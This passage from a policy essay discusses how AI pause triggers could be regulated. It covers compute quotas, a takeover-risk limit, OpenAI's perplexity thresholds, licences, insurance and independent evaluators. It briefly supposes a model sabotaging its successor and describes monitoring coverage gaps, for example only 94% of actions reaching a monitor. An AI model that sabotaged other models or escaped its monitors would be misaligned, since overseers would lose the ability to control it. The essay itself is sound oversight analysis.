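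Bullock questions Anthropic's sincerity. He liked the essay but noted that the only federal bill the company had supported was its own October draft, which did little of what the essay recommends. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now argues that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei promises to make such a law one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying in 2027 will be a good test of its sincerity.

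### Limits on computing and on risk

The AI Futures Project would rather regulate quantities that are easier to check. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it suggests, for example, that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. Auditors could verify this from usage records without deciding how dangerous any model was. It also suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, a much longer wait than Amodei's.

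The group admits that computing limits are blunt. Most of the time they gain comes while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is worth less, and they don't specifically address a model caught sabotaging its successor. The group would therefore ideally set a legal limit on risk itself, with independent assessors estimating each company's risk.

Its illustrative limit on the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined chance would be about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). The group considers this enormously high and offers it only as an improvement on an assumed 75% without regulation. No bank supervisor would accept a plan with such a target. Such a limit also depends on estimates that nobody can check against past cases, so it makes a poor legal trigger for now.

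### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them will cross until their safeguards improve. The company repeated the proposal eight days later. A News reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

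To measure how capable a model is, he suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on for n tokens of text it has not seen. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the main figures. The last column converts them to a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

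| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Perplexity has several advantages as a legal indicator. A developer can measure it often and with little compute during pretraining, before the model becomes a product, and it does not saturate as quickly as a set of tasks. A model also cannot easily fake it by recognizing that it is being tested.

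Comparing companies is much harder, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, with a loss of 0.2 per byte, but the first company's tokens average four bytes and the second's average three. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, so a rule that requires a pause below 0.7 would stop only the second company. Microsoft has suggested dividing by bytes instead of tokens, which solves this problem, but the companies would still need to use the same test text. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and OpenAI could hardly share that code with every rival.

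Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokens, and got 0.819. A government laboratory could keep a secret set of texts and run the same comparison for every developer.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, especially in reasoning, which perplexity does not capture. A developer approaching a legal perplexity limit could stop pretraining just short of it and keep making the model more capable by other means. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning adds capability without lowering perplexity, and that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear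 at which level of perplexity. A law could use perplexity as an early alert, but would need other tests to determine when a model has become dangerous.

Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. No other developer had agreed to the plan when he published it, although Microsoft backs the sharing of figures. Until developers sign an agreement or a legislature passes a law, OpenAI can exceed any level.

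### Regulators, large companies and rivals abroad

A regulator with the power to stop a model can also misuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). The concern is plausible because the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before it forced the company to suspend its models. The AI Futures Project raises a similar concern about its own favored design, noting that officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish one company, while a cap on computing would apply equally to all.

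Anthropic's October draft addresses this by requiring a judge's approval first. That protects the company, but the model may keep running until the judge rules. It would be safer to let a short hold take effect immediately and give the company a hearing within days. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach, with emergency restrictions followed by review. The agency should also publish its reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

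Another fear is that large companies will use the rules against small ones. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. The proposals mostly exempt small firms. Anthropic's June framework, for example, covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. A better argument for this concern is the shortage of qualified assessors, which Amuse on X emphasizes. A company that has just become large enough to need an assessor might wait months for one, while its established rivals already have theirs. The law could let the company proceed under temporary conditions if the delay was not its fault.

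Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By Lifland's estimates, a waiting period would shorten that lead by a few months if China did nothing similar. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to copy or steal. This probably offsets only part of the loss. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. EU law already reaches some foreign companies, because it applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU.

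In the United States, even a domestic law is unlikely to pass. After November's elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, but a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Trump also opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 40 representatives and 11 senators from outside their party. 80,000 Hours sees better prospects for narrower measures, possibly including kill switches, so Congress may require developers to have a way to stop before it passes a law that makes them do so.

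Legislation is also slow to change. A law that fixed a threshold of 32 hours could be out of date within a year. The EU avoided this problem for banks by leaving the details of recovery indicators to the European Banking Authority (EBA), and an AI law could likewise let an agency set the details of pause triggers.

### Licenses, contracts and insurance

A bank needs a license to take deposits, and the authorities can withdraw that license. Lawmakers could similarly require companies to have a license to train models above a certain size, and make an approved pause trigger one of its conditions. The developer would then have to show that its trigger was adequate before training began, and the agency would not need to win a case in the middle of a training run. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues for licensing on the grounds that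 fines and compensation work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody can do after a catastrophe.

An agency might never withdraw the license of a company whose models run in hospitals and banks, because the penalty is so severe. The license should therefore allow smaller penalties, such as a ban on new training runs while existing models stay in use.

Contracts can bind a developer without a new law. A hospital group could require its supplier to report any breach of a safeguard trigger within a day, and to provide an older model if it withdrew the current one. Baker Botts expects safety testing and incident reporting to influence future contracts with AI suppliers. But customers mainly want a service that works, so they have little reason to pay for a promise to stop training the next model, and they may prefer that a developer keep a risky model running. A government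 that buys AI could ask for more, since it is also responsible for public safety.

An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that has no pause trigger, or charge it more, but the insurer's own losses are capped at the policy limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $50 billion in damage, and the policy limit is $500 million. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $5 million, so it has no financial reason to demand precautions that cost more than $5 million a year. Insurance is better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to the dangers that most justify a pause.

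Existing contracts often discourage a pause. The same opinion article cites reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel. On those figures, it would owe roughly $41 billion a year, or more than $110 million a day, whether or not it trains anything. It can use the chips to serve customers during a pause, but only if there is enough demand.

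Lawsuits could also put some pressure on developers to obey their triggers. If a developer ignored its own published trigger and someone was hurt, a lawyer would cite the breach as evidence of carelessness. Amodei argues that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from such claims. But without a legal duty to have a trigger, a developer worried about lawsuits might publish a vague one, or none.

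### Evaluators with a legal role

Evaluators inside a company can see a breach sooner than a court, a customer or an insurer. Anthropic's October draft would legally require outside evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the pay did not depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That rule leaves open who chooses the evaluators, a question that The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* also raises about Amodei's plan. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may be lenient even if the pay does not depend on the findings.

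Banks also pay fees for their own supervision, but the supervisor hires the examiners and decides where to send them. An AI agency could likewise charge each developer a fee, assign evaluators for a fixed term, and have the sole power to dismiss them. The evaluators would need the same readings management gets. At the invented developer, they would have seen on Wednesday morning that only 94% of the model's actions had reached the monitor. If management had neither ended internal use nor justified its refusal by 11 a.m. on Thursday, the agency could have ordered the shutdown the company's own plan called for.
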